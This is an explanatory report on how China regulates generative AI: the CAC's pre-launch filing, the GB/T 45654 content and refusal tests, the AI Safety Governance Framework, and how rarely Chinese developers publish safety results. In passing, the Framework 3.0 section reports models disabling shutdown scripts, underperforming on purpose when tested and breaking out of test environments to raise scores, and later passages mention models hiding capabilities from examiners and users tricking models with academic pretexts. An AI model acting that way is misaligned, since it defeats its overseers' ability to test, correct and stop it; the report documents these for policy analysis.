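# Chinese government regulation and public safety disclosure by AI developers

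## What must a developer show the Chinese government before launching a model?

China controls generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) largely through checks before launch. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the mainland public must test it for safety, give the results to the government and wait for a filing number. It doesn't have to share the results with anyone else. Some developers publish their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card, but most Chinese models are released without one. The confidential procedure may help explain the missing public reports, depending on what it involves and whether it stops companies from publishing.

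### The regulator, the rules and the standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, runs the procedure under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other agencies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that rules of this kind bind companies, although they rank below national laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

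The technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards but does not enforce them. Its standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so testing in another way does not in itself break the law. In practice companies follow it, and the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), makes the reason fairly clear. TC260 wrote the standard to support filing and offers it to regulators and outside testers as a reference, so a company that used its own method would have to persuade officials who are working from the standard. Pi and colleagues call it a "de facto compliance benchmark". DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are among the organisations that drafted it.

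The legal link between the binding rules and the recommended standard is loose. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires certain providers to carry out a safety assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but does not name the provisions (English text from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators differ. The law firm Zhong Lun complained early on, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, that regulators in 2023 were demanding assessment reports of over a hundred pages without a clear statutory basis. Much of what follows is therefore administrative practice, which can change without a change in the rules.

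### Which services must file

The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet regulation and has no precise definition. According to Pi and colleagues, officials apply it to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces (APIs) that users can access. The duty may also extend to some products meant only for business customers. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in the spring of 2024, and it relays industry anecdotes of companies having to file such products. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

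Companies face two filings. The older one covers algorithms and comes from 2022 rules on recommendation systems, which let providers file up to ten working days after launching a service. Bit Wise found that lawyers regarded this filing as largely a formality. The second applies only to generative AI. It comes before launch, and officials test the model as part of it. "Filing" from here on means this second procedure.

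### From form to filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, sets out the steps. A company first reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts. The provincial office then reads the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. The company gets its filing number only after this national review.

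The dossier contains the filing form, the safety assessment report, the service agreement and privacy policy for users, the rules that annotators followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the bank of test questions. The company also describes its algorithm, its training data and how it moderates content. It supplies two kinds of test account, one with its moderation layer and one without. The second kind lets examiners see the model's unfiltered output, so they can learn much more about the model than an ordinary customer can.

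The examiners' questions are not public. The insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected content control to come first, and some described several rounds of retraining before the CAC was satisfied. A few said that the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies. They disagreed on whether provincial offices test models or merely forward paperwork, but the Guangzhou guide shows that Guangdong province does test them. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

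Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a time limit for the review, and there is little evidence of how long it takes. Baidu released its Ernie Bot on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, according to Compliance Week. That interval is weak evidence of the review's length, because regulators may have been examining the product for months. Bit Wise suggests that some applicants could spend a long time repeating the cycle of testing and adjustment.

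Scholars have disagreed about whether this procedure is a licence or just a record. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observations that firms now merely register their assessments, with Matt Sheehan, who argued that officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since a company gets no number until both levels of the CAC have passed the model. The procedure therefore works as a licence. Unlike with most licences, no company formally fails, because it can always adjust the model and try again.

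A lighter procedure, registration, covers services that use an API or other means to call a model someone else has already filed. Local CAC offices handle it, and the applicant submits no safety assessment report. This makes sense only if the underlying model has been through the full review. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (AGORA, 2024), the forerunner of the present standard, included that condition by requiring providers that built on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one.

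By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, including 133 filings and 224 registrations in September and October, according to the latest official count in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals were 302 and 105 at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 and 435 a year later, according to China Policy. Readers can't calculate a pass rate from these figures because the CAC publishes only the successes.

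### Penalties

Article 21 of the Interim Measures mostly refers officials to the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The drafters first included fines but later removed them, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though a company can still be fined under the other statutes. Article 20 allows "technical measures" against a service run from abroad, which Pillsbury's lawyers interpret as blocking.

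For most companies, the penalty that matters in practice is probably losing access to the market. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores have removed non-compliant apps and now ask for an algorithm registration number before listing a new one. Shenzhen has also encouraged registration by offering subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, records that the CAC acted against more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That figure covers violations in general, not only missing filings.

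### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The table compares the contents of the dossier, according to the Guangzhou bureau and Pi and colleagues, with what the public can see. The public fields are those Pi and colleagues found in the CAC's register of algorithms. The CAC announces filed generative AI services and their numbers in a separate list.

| Subject | What the CAC receives | What the public notices contain |
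|---|---|---|
| Company and product | Business licence, identity of the responsible persons, product details, monthly active users | Company name, application name, main purpose, filing number |
| Algorithm | Detailed technical description | Name and category, with a short plain-language account of how it works |
| Training data | Description of the data, annotation rules | Nothing |
| Safety tests | Assessment report, bank of test questions | Nothing |
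| Filters | Blocked keywords, moderation methods | Nothing |
| Access to the model | Test accounts with and without moderation | Nothing |

The public learns little about safety from the other disclosure duties. The operator of a live service must display the name and number of the filed model it uses. Under section 6.2 of GB/T 45654, providers are to tell users which users and uses the service suits, its limitations, and what personal information it collects, and to give a summary of the models and algorithms it uses, but the section does not list test results. An outsider who finds a service in the CAC's notices can conclude that it passed, but cannot learn from them what examiners asked it, how it scored or how many attempts it needed.

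Pi and colleagues contrast this with Britain's register of algorithms in government, where departments publish long entries, including risk assessments, but no regulator reviews them.

### May a company publish its own results?

Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the confidentiality clause, is the obvious place to look for a prohibition. It requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data, annotation rules and algorithms on request. It also requires the "relevant bodies and personnel" who take part in safety assessments and inspections to keep confidential any state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information they learn while performing their duties.

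So the clause protects a company's secrets by binding officials and the outside laboratories that test on their behalf. A company is still free to disclose its own commercial secrets, even if assessing its own model could be read as "participating" in an assessment. An outside tester would presumably need the company's consent before publishing anything.

No other clause of the Interim Measures bars providers from publishing their test results. Article 4 offers mild support for publication, since it requires providers to take "effective measures to increase transparency", but nobody appears to read that as a duty to release test scores.

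Two other bodies of law could limit what goes into a report. State-secrets law would matter if a result touched on classified information, as could happen in tests involving weapons or government networks. The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products restrict the publication of software flaws, so a developer whose model discovered an unpatched flaw might have to withhold the details. Neither seems to prevent a developer from publishing how often a model refuses dangerous requests. It is less clear whether a developer could publish a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, because such a method resembles a software vulnerability but may not count as one. Overall, Chinese law appears to contain no general ban on public evaluation reports, though it may restrict particular findings.

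### Open weights first, chatbot later

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company might upload the weights of a new model to a foreign hosting site and, three months later, launch a chatbot in China that runs on it.

The company must complete its filing before the chatbot opens, because the chatbot is a service to the mainland public. Whether it must file before uploading the weights is less clear. The Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in the mainland, and Article 22 extends the term "provider" to those who offer a service through a programming interface. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, and the company does not run them for anyone when it uploads them, so the upload is arguably not a service. On that reading, the company has no duty to file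 at the upload, and people around the world can have the model for three months before any Chinese official needs to see a safety test.

The text does not quite settle the matter, since mainland users may be able to reach the foreign site and the Interim Measures do not mention weights. Pillsbury notes that a broad interpretation would cover developers as well as operators wherever the technology is offered to the public in China. Pi and colleagues likewise describe the filing as covering models before or as they are released to the public "or to third-party developers". Practice favours the narrow reading. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop open-weight releases, and infers from its inaction that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. He also observes that Chinese rules are unusually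 well developed for services hosted inside the country. It is not known whether officials saw any of the three models informally before release.

Under TC260's 2024 document, a Chinese company could not build a public service on another developer's newly uploaded weights until someone had filed the model. A developer that wants domestic customers therefore has a reason to file early, but one that mainly wants foreign users does not.

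Since October 2026 the company has also had to consider export control. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) requires exporters to register before they transfer any of 23 listed AI technologies abroad, until a revised export catalogue takes effect. The ministry excludes technology that is already open source, but a model is not yet public when it is first uploaded. Licensing mainland technology for use overseas requires registration, and it is unclear whether that includes an open licence that anyone can accept. The final rules should be lenient, because a ministry spokesperson quoted in Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology and said that access through APIs, apps and websites would fall outside the controls. The main entries on the interim form are the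 parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, and they do not include a safety assessment.

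## What do the required safety tests measure?

The tests in GB/T 45654 mainly measure how often a model produces content that China prohibits. The tester asks the model a set of questions, counts the unacceptable answers and compares the count with a pass mark. The standard also covers the training data and how the service is run, which the tester checks by sampling data and reading company documents.

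Most of this comes from the standard's forerunner, TC260-003, which TC260 released in February 2024 and which is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It had no legal force and was not a national standard, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* described it as an essential tool for regulators. GB/T 45654 kept TC260-003's 31 risks and pass marks, and added detailed instructions for checking each requirement. It dropped a supply-chain check on chips and the rule that a service built on another company's model must use a filed one. Without that rule, a company that builds on an unfiled model presumably has to file it.

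### The 31 risks

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 risks, which the standard sorts into five groups. The table gives the minimum number of questions a company must write for each risk, according to CSET's translation.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Content questions per risk | Refusal questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 | 20 |
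| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 | None |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 | None |
| Accuracy and reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 20 | None |

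The minimums for content questions add up to 1,130, of which 850 concern socialist core values or discrimination. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, with group minimums only for those same two groups. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, concluded from a 2024 draft with the same structure that political censorship is the main priority. That seems right, although the socialist core values group also includes violence and pornography, which many other countries restrict.

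The standard lists the risks but barely defines them. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a set of sample questions that were marketed by their sellers as a supplement to the standard. One of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write them. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism or extremism. The set is not official, and companies may write very different questions.

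Some chatbots answer as if their developers had trained them on such questions. China Media Project asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied only that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also praised the government's work. A few prompts can't show how common such answers are, but they illustrate that an answer can be "safe" under the standard without being informative.

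### Three tests of the model's answers

The content test draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The tester picks at least 1,000 at random, and people read the answers. The tester also runs a sample of at least 1,000 through software that looks for keywords or sorts text into categories. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk.

The refusal test draws from a set of at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, all on socialist core values or discrimination. The tester picks at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those picked.

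The answering test checks that a model doesn't refuse too often. It uses at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. The tester again picks at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The model therefore has to discuss China's political system without producing anything prohibited, so a company can't pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

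Companies must update the content and refusal banks at least once a month. The banks must cover every language the service supports, but the pass marks apply to the whole sample, so a model that does well in Chinese could pass even if it does badly in English.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. Users should see fewer bad answers than this mark allows, because the company must also screen what they type and can block some of the model's replies. The 90% mark is the only one of the three in the standard's main text. The other two marks and the sample sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

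None of the tests requires anyone to attack the model. Bit Wise pointed out that a model could pass the draft's question-and-answer tests and still comply when a user asked the same thing under an academic pretext. The final version has the same weakness. It calls for companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but the tester checks this by reading the company's procedures and logs. China Media Project describes the question bank as "red-teaming", but that term usually means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, which is a much harder test than asking fixed questions and marking the replies.

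### How much a model can get wrong

At the minimum sample sizes, a model can pass even if it gives 100 bad answers out of 1,000, answers 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused, and refuses 15 of the 300 it should have answered.

The tests have no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 50 questions about separatism in a bank of 2,000, and its model gives a prohibited answer to every one. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. Even if the sample included all 50, the model could give another 50 bad answers on other subjects and pass, because 100 failures are allowed. The model could instead fail all 100 questions in the commercial group, 20 for each of five risks, and still pass.

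The refusal test is stricter. If a bank of 500 questions includes 20 on separatism, a sample of 300 will contain 12 of them on average. A model that answered all of those and refused everything else would usually pass, because the test allows up to 15 answers. About one sample in twenty would contain 16 or more, and the model would fail. But the company draws the sample for its own assessment and could presumably draw another.

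Officials may well be stricter than the standard. Bit Wise cites a report by NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 content questions. It has a commercial reason to make compliance sound difficult, but its claim that officials demand more is plausible. At 97%, a model could miss only nine refusals out of 300, so a model that answered every separatism question would usually fail the test. A larger content bank would not help by itself, because the minimum would still be 50 questions per risk, which is only 1% of a bank of 5,000.

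The CAC also runs its own tests during filing, and examiners are very unlikely to accept a model that advocates separatism whenever the subject comes up. The gap probably matters more for risks that officials care less about, such as copyright or trade secrets.

### Training data

Companies must sample each source of training data, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", they must not use the source. This phrase mainly refers to the risks in the table, except the two on accuracy and reliability.

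The training data must meet higher pass marks than the model's answers. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. Bit Wise reports that Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out". The idea is that a model that never sees prohibited material should be less likely to produce it.

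Companies must also keep records of where the data came from, follow the licences of open-source datasets and get consent for personal information. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could hide non-compliant data. This may be the weakest part of the assessment in practice, since a regulator can test a model but can't easily find out what data it was trained on. An Alibaba article of April 2024 called for lighter control of training data and more reliance on restricting outputs, but the final standard kept the limits on training data.

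Two companion standards cover data annotation and training data in more detail. China finalised both in April 2025, but CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) had found no public full text of either by 19 December. Outsiders therefore had trouble learning some of the rules, let alone how companies scored under them.

### Updates and public information

A pass does not cover every later version of a model. Companies need a procedure for repeating their own assessment after an "important" update, and the tester checks for a record of each repeat assessment. The standard doesn't define "important", so a company has some freedom to treat a new version as a minor change. The standard also doesn't require companies to send the new results to the CAC.

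Clause 6.2 sets out what providers must tell users, such as a service's suitable uses and limitations. A company that offers its model through an API puts the same information in the documentation. Identifying the underlying foundation model is optional under the standard.

The clause does not require companies to publish test results, so a company whose model gave clean answers 91% of the time can publish the same page as one whose model did so 99% of the time. A company could list the kinds of question its model handles badly under "limitations", but the tester checks only that users receive some information about limitations.

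### Content and capability

In each of these model tests, someone decides whether an answer is acceptable, whereas a capability test measures what the model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods developers use to test for dangerous capabilities. Testers can ask questions that require dangerous knowledge, give the model a task with many steps, such as breaking into a test network, or run an "uplift" study, which measures how much the model helps people beyond the tools they already have.

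A content test and a capability test can give opposite results. A model that could explain how to produce a dangerous virus but refused every question about it would score perfectly on those questions in a refusal test. A capability test that got past the refusals would reveal a serious danger. The refusals offer some protection when the model runs on the company's own servers, but much less when the model is open-weight, because people who download it can train it to stop refusing. A weak model that repeated ethnic slurs would fail the content test even though it could not help anyone build a weapon.

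GB/T 45654 does not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, or whether it could evade human control. A dangerous answer might still fall under one of the 31 risks. Instructions for making a bomb could count as promoting terrorism or violence, or as endangering someone's health. The item "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" is broad enough to include weapon designs or malicious code if Chinese law bans their distribution.

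But companies don't have to ask about any of these things. They could fill the 50 questions on terrorism with slogans and propaganda, and the sample questions about research and art suggest that some testers interpret the item politically. Every failure also counts the same, so a recipe for a nerve agent and an insult to people from a particular province would each be one of the 100 bad answers allowed.

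*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that users could trick several Chinese models into giving dangerous information, and more easily in English than in Chinese. The same models might not give this information in the filed Chinese services, which have additional filters.

TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk of generative AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. GB/T 45654 omits this passage, but the omission had a limited effect because TC260-003 had no questions, samples or pass marks for any of those risks.

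Zhang and colleagues treat the old passage as a precedent and propose adding tests for catastrophic risks to the existing assessment. They also argue that the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 show that regulators are willing to set capability-based standards. The thresholds do show that regulators will make launch depend on numerical results, but those results are counts of unacceptable answers and items of data. Testing what a model can do would need different methods and probably different testers.

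TC260 and other authorities are working on further tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led project had begun building a safety benchmark by July 2026, with data leaks and hallucinations among its concerns. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 also made the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, one of six priorities in its 2026 work plan. A standard for testing agents would come closer to measuring capability, because testers would have to observe what the system does as well as read what it writes.

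## Does Chinese policy ask for tests of catastrophic risks, or for their publication?

Chinese officials have warned AI companies, mostly in guidance, about frontier risks. These are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. No binding national rule seems to require developers to test for these dangers before launch, or to publish the results if they do.

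The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI, suggests countermeasures and gives advice to developers, operators and users. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of law, writes in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A company that ignores it may have to explain why the next time it needs something from the CAC.

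### The three versions

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, in support of a Chinese diplomatic programme called the Global AI Governance Initiative. The English text already covered the main frontier risks. It warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and could find and exploit software flaws automatically. It also raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described this as "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

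TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. Its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version kept the overall structure but refined the list of risks and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, single out its fuller treatment of weapons, loss of control and open-weight models.

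The drafters worried that extremists could use AI to retrieve dangerous knowledge, and proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This filtering is a precaution, and a developer would still have to test the finished model to learn whether it had worked. To guard against loss of control, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They also warned that defects in open-weight models could spread to every product built on them and that criminals could train malicious versions. The only remedy they offered was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

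Version 3.0, the current one, came out on 14 September 2026. The CAC again guided the work, and the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among its drafters. The biggest change is the attention to AI agents, which have their own nine-page appendix.

The tone of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is also more alarmed. Its preface describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the question of whether its development will outrun human prediction and control. A box on unexpected behaviour cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also cites repeated cases in which advanced models carried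 out multi-step simulated cyberattacks on their own.

They are less definite about what to do. One general principle is to "actively research" shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests China does not think it has adequate ones yet. The same passage makes innovation the first priority. Version 3.0 is non-binding, but it also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprint of a state television programme.

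It is hard to tell how much weight the leadership gives to any of this. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the speaker thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind about it. Version 3.0 fits that description, since its drafters take the dangers seriously but leave most of the hard decisions to others.

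### Testing and disclosure in the Framework

The Framework has included testing since version 1.0, in which TC260 advised developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports analysing safety problems and proposing improvements. It did not say who should read these reports, and they sound internal. TC260 separately advised service providers to publicise a product's capabilities, limitations, intended users and uses, but a company could do this without releasing any test results. The disclosure clause in GB/T 45654 has much the same gap.

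Version 2.0 added a recommendation to establish "an AI safety assessment system" and called for countries to share information about new AI threats. That information would go mainly to other governments, and a warning about a threat is different from a report on how a named model performed.

In version 3.0, TC260 comes closest to arguing for disclosure when it criticises closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It objects that the vendor alone designs the safety mechanisms, that the rules are opaque and that outsiders struggle to audit or verify them. Public evaluation reports would ease that problem a little, since outsiders could at least see what the vendor had tested. TC260's complaint about open-weight models is instead that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't send a fix to every copy. TC260 also wants AI development to be "transparent", but it doesn't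 say to whom, or specify that this includes test results.

The officials who explained version 3.0 discussed checks but not publication. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. All of this could happen confidentially, but it would still improve on self-assessment alone, because a third party has less reason to overlook a bad result.

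In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, said that compliance testing was incomplete. He wanted regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If these gaps concern the regulator's own technicians, new tests may well cover them first and biological weapons later. Guardrail tests would also help with frontier risks, though they would not measure capability.

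### How guidance becomes a condition of filing

Non-binding guidance can matter a great deal in China, because TC260 can turn it into a standard and the CAC can then ask for evidence of compliance when a company files its model. The labelling of AI-generated content has gone through all of these steps. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer note that some of those standards on labelling were in force by October.

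The CAC and three other agencies issued binding measures on labelling in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory national standard. Providers must also supply material about their labels during algorithm filing and safety assessment. In about a year, labelling went from an item in a voluntary framework to something companies have to document for the regulator.

But the speed of the labelling rules is weak evidence that tests for frontier risks will follow quickly. The Interim Measures had already required providers to label generated images and video in 2023, before the Framework was published. It is also much easier to check whether a picture has a label than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing a model for that risk requires biologists, secure procedures and some agreement about how much help is too much.

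The history of GB/T 45654 suggests the opposite. TC260 published version 1.0 of the Framework, which warns about weapons and self-replication, and the following year left a similar passage from TC260-003 out of GB/T 45654, the national standard. The warnings in the Framework were growing at the time, but only the standard matters for filing.

### Standards and laws in preparation

Several other projects touch on frontier risks. The table shows the latest reported stage of each.

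| Project | Latest reported stage | Possible bearing on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| National standard on risk grading | TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 | Could set stricter duties for more capable or widely used systems |
| TC260 guide to AI emergencies | TC260 released it in September 2025 | Covers the response to an incident, not tests before launch |
| National standard on alignment evaluation | Draft | Could test whether a model behaves as its developers intend |
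| Shanghai standard on multimodal models | Draft | Could try out tests locally before a national standard exists |
| State-led safety benchmark | Under construction in July 2026 | Known concerns include data leaks and hallucinations |
| AI legislation and life-cycle standards | Official promise of November 2026 | Could reach models before they become public services |

The standard on risk grading may be the most important, because a regulator needs a way to decide which models deserve expensive tests. TC260 called for organisations to help write it only ten days after releasing version 2.0. Under the proposal, a grade would depend on a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Sheehan and Singer considered the scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic. A grade alone would also not specify what a developer should measure. The guide to emergencies is narrower. Concordia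 AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as a way to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, which is useful after something has gone wrong.

New legislation could go further. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". Such standards might cover training and internal use, which the current filing mostly does not. Experts have also been circulating draft AI laws, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These efforts may not produce a single AI law. In 2025 the government preferred to add AI provisions to existing statutes, and Concordia AI observed that one such revision created no new binding obligations for developers.

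The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that no binding national rule or national standard in China explicitly addressed frontier risks. That still appears to be right, because Version 3.0, which came later, is guidance and the November promise is not yet a rule. Frontier risks can still be covered indirectly, since a dangerous answer can fail under one of the 31 risks, such as terrorism, but no company has to test for such answers.

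Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, interpret the Framework as a roadmap for domestic standards. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and that version 1.0 had already led to standards in China. This is persuasive evidence that the Framework is meant for a domestic audience. It is less helpful for forecasting standards on frontier risks, because the Framework lists nearly thirty risks and officials can choose which to address first. So far they have chosen labelling and content. Sheehan and Singer's reading is compatible with that of the Future of Life Institute, which describes how far the standards had got at the time rather than where they may be heading.

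A national AI safety institute might speed this up by developing the tests. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence "a pivotal moment" for the governance of frontier AI in China. But it is not a regulator and has no formal role in filing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected a new world AI organisation to replace it as China's main international vehicle for AI safety. In version 3.0, TC260 does give the World AI Cooperation Organization a prominent place in its plans for international work. However, an organisation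 built for diplomacy may not help an examiner in Guangzhou decide whether a model is dangerous.

### Could the CAC use filing to stop a dangerous model?

The CAC may not need a new law to hold back a model that worries it. Its examiners could use their unmoderated test account to ask about pathogens or malicious code as well as politics. If they disliked the answers, they could withhold the filing number and make the company keep adjusting the model for as long as they wished. Few governments already run a comparable checkpoint, with staff and paperwork in place and companies accustomed to complying.

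Adding proper capability tests, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would be a bigger step, but it could be done by revising GB/T 45654 or changing what provincial offices ask for. Some of this testing may already have been done, and the CAC could ask to see the results. Concordia AI reports that the think tank that played down loss of control also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 for assessing cyber, chemical and biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

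The method has practical limits. Examiners who are good at spotting prohibited content may know little about virology, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. A capable model might also hide what it can do, a behaviour TC260 lists in version 3.0. This would undermine a government test as easily as a company's. Repeated informal delays would leave developers unsure what standard they had to meet.

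A more basic problem is that a company files only after it has trained the model, and by then it may have been using the model internally for months. An agent could escape from a test environment, or a thief could copy the weights, before the company files. Open weights are even harder to control. If a developer uploaded a dangerous model before filing, the CAC could keep the developer's chatbot off the Chinese market, but it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

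## What do Chinese developers publish, and does regulation explain it?

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for the models they release. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 specific models (3.6%), and only nine models (1.1%) had such results by launch. These figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story.

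SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

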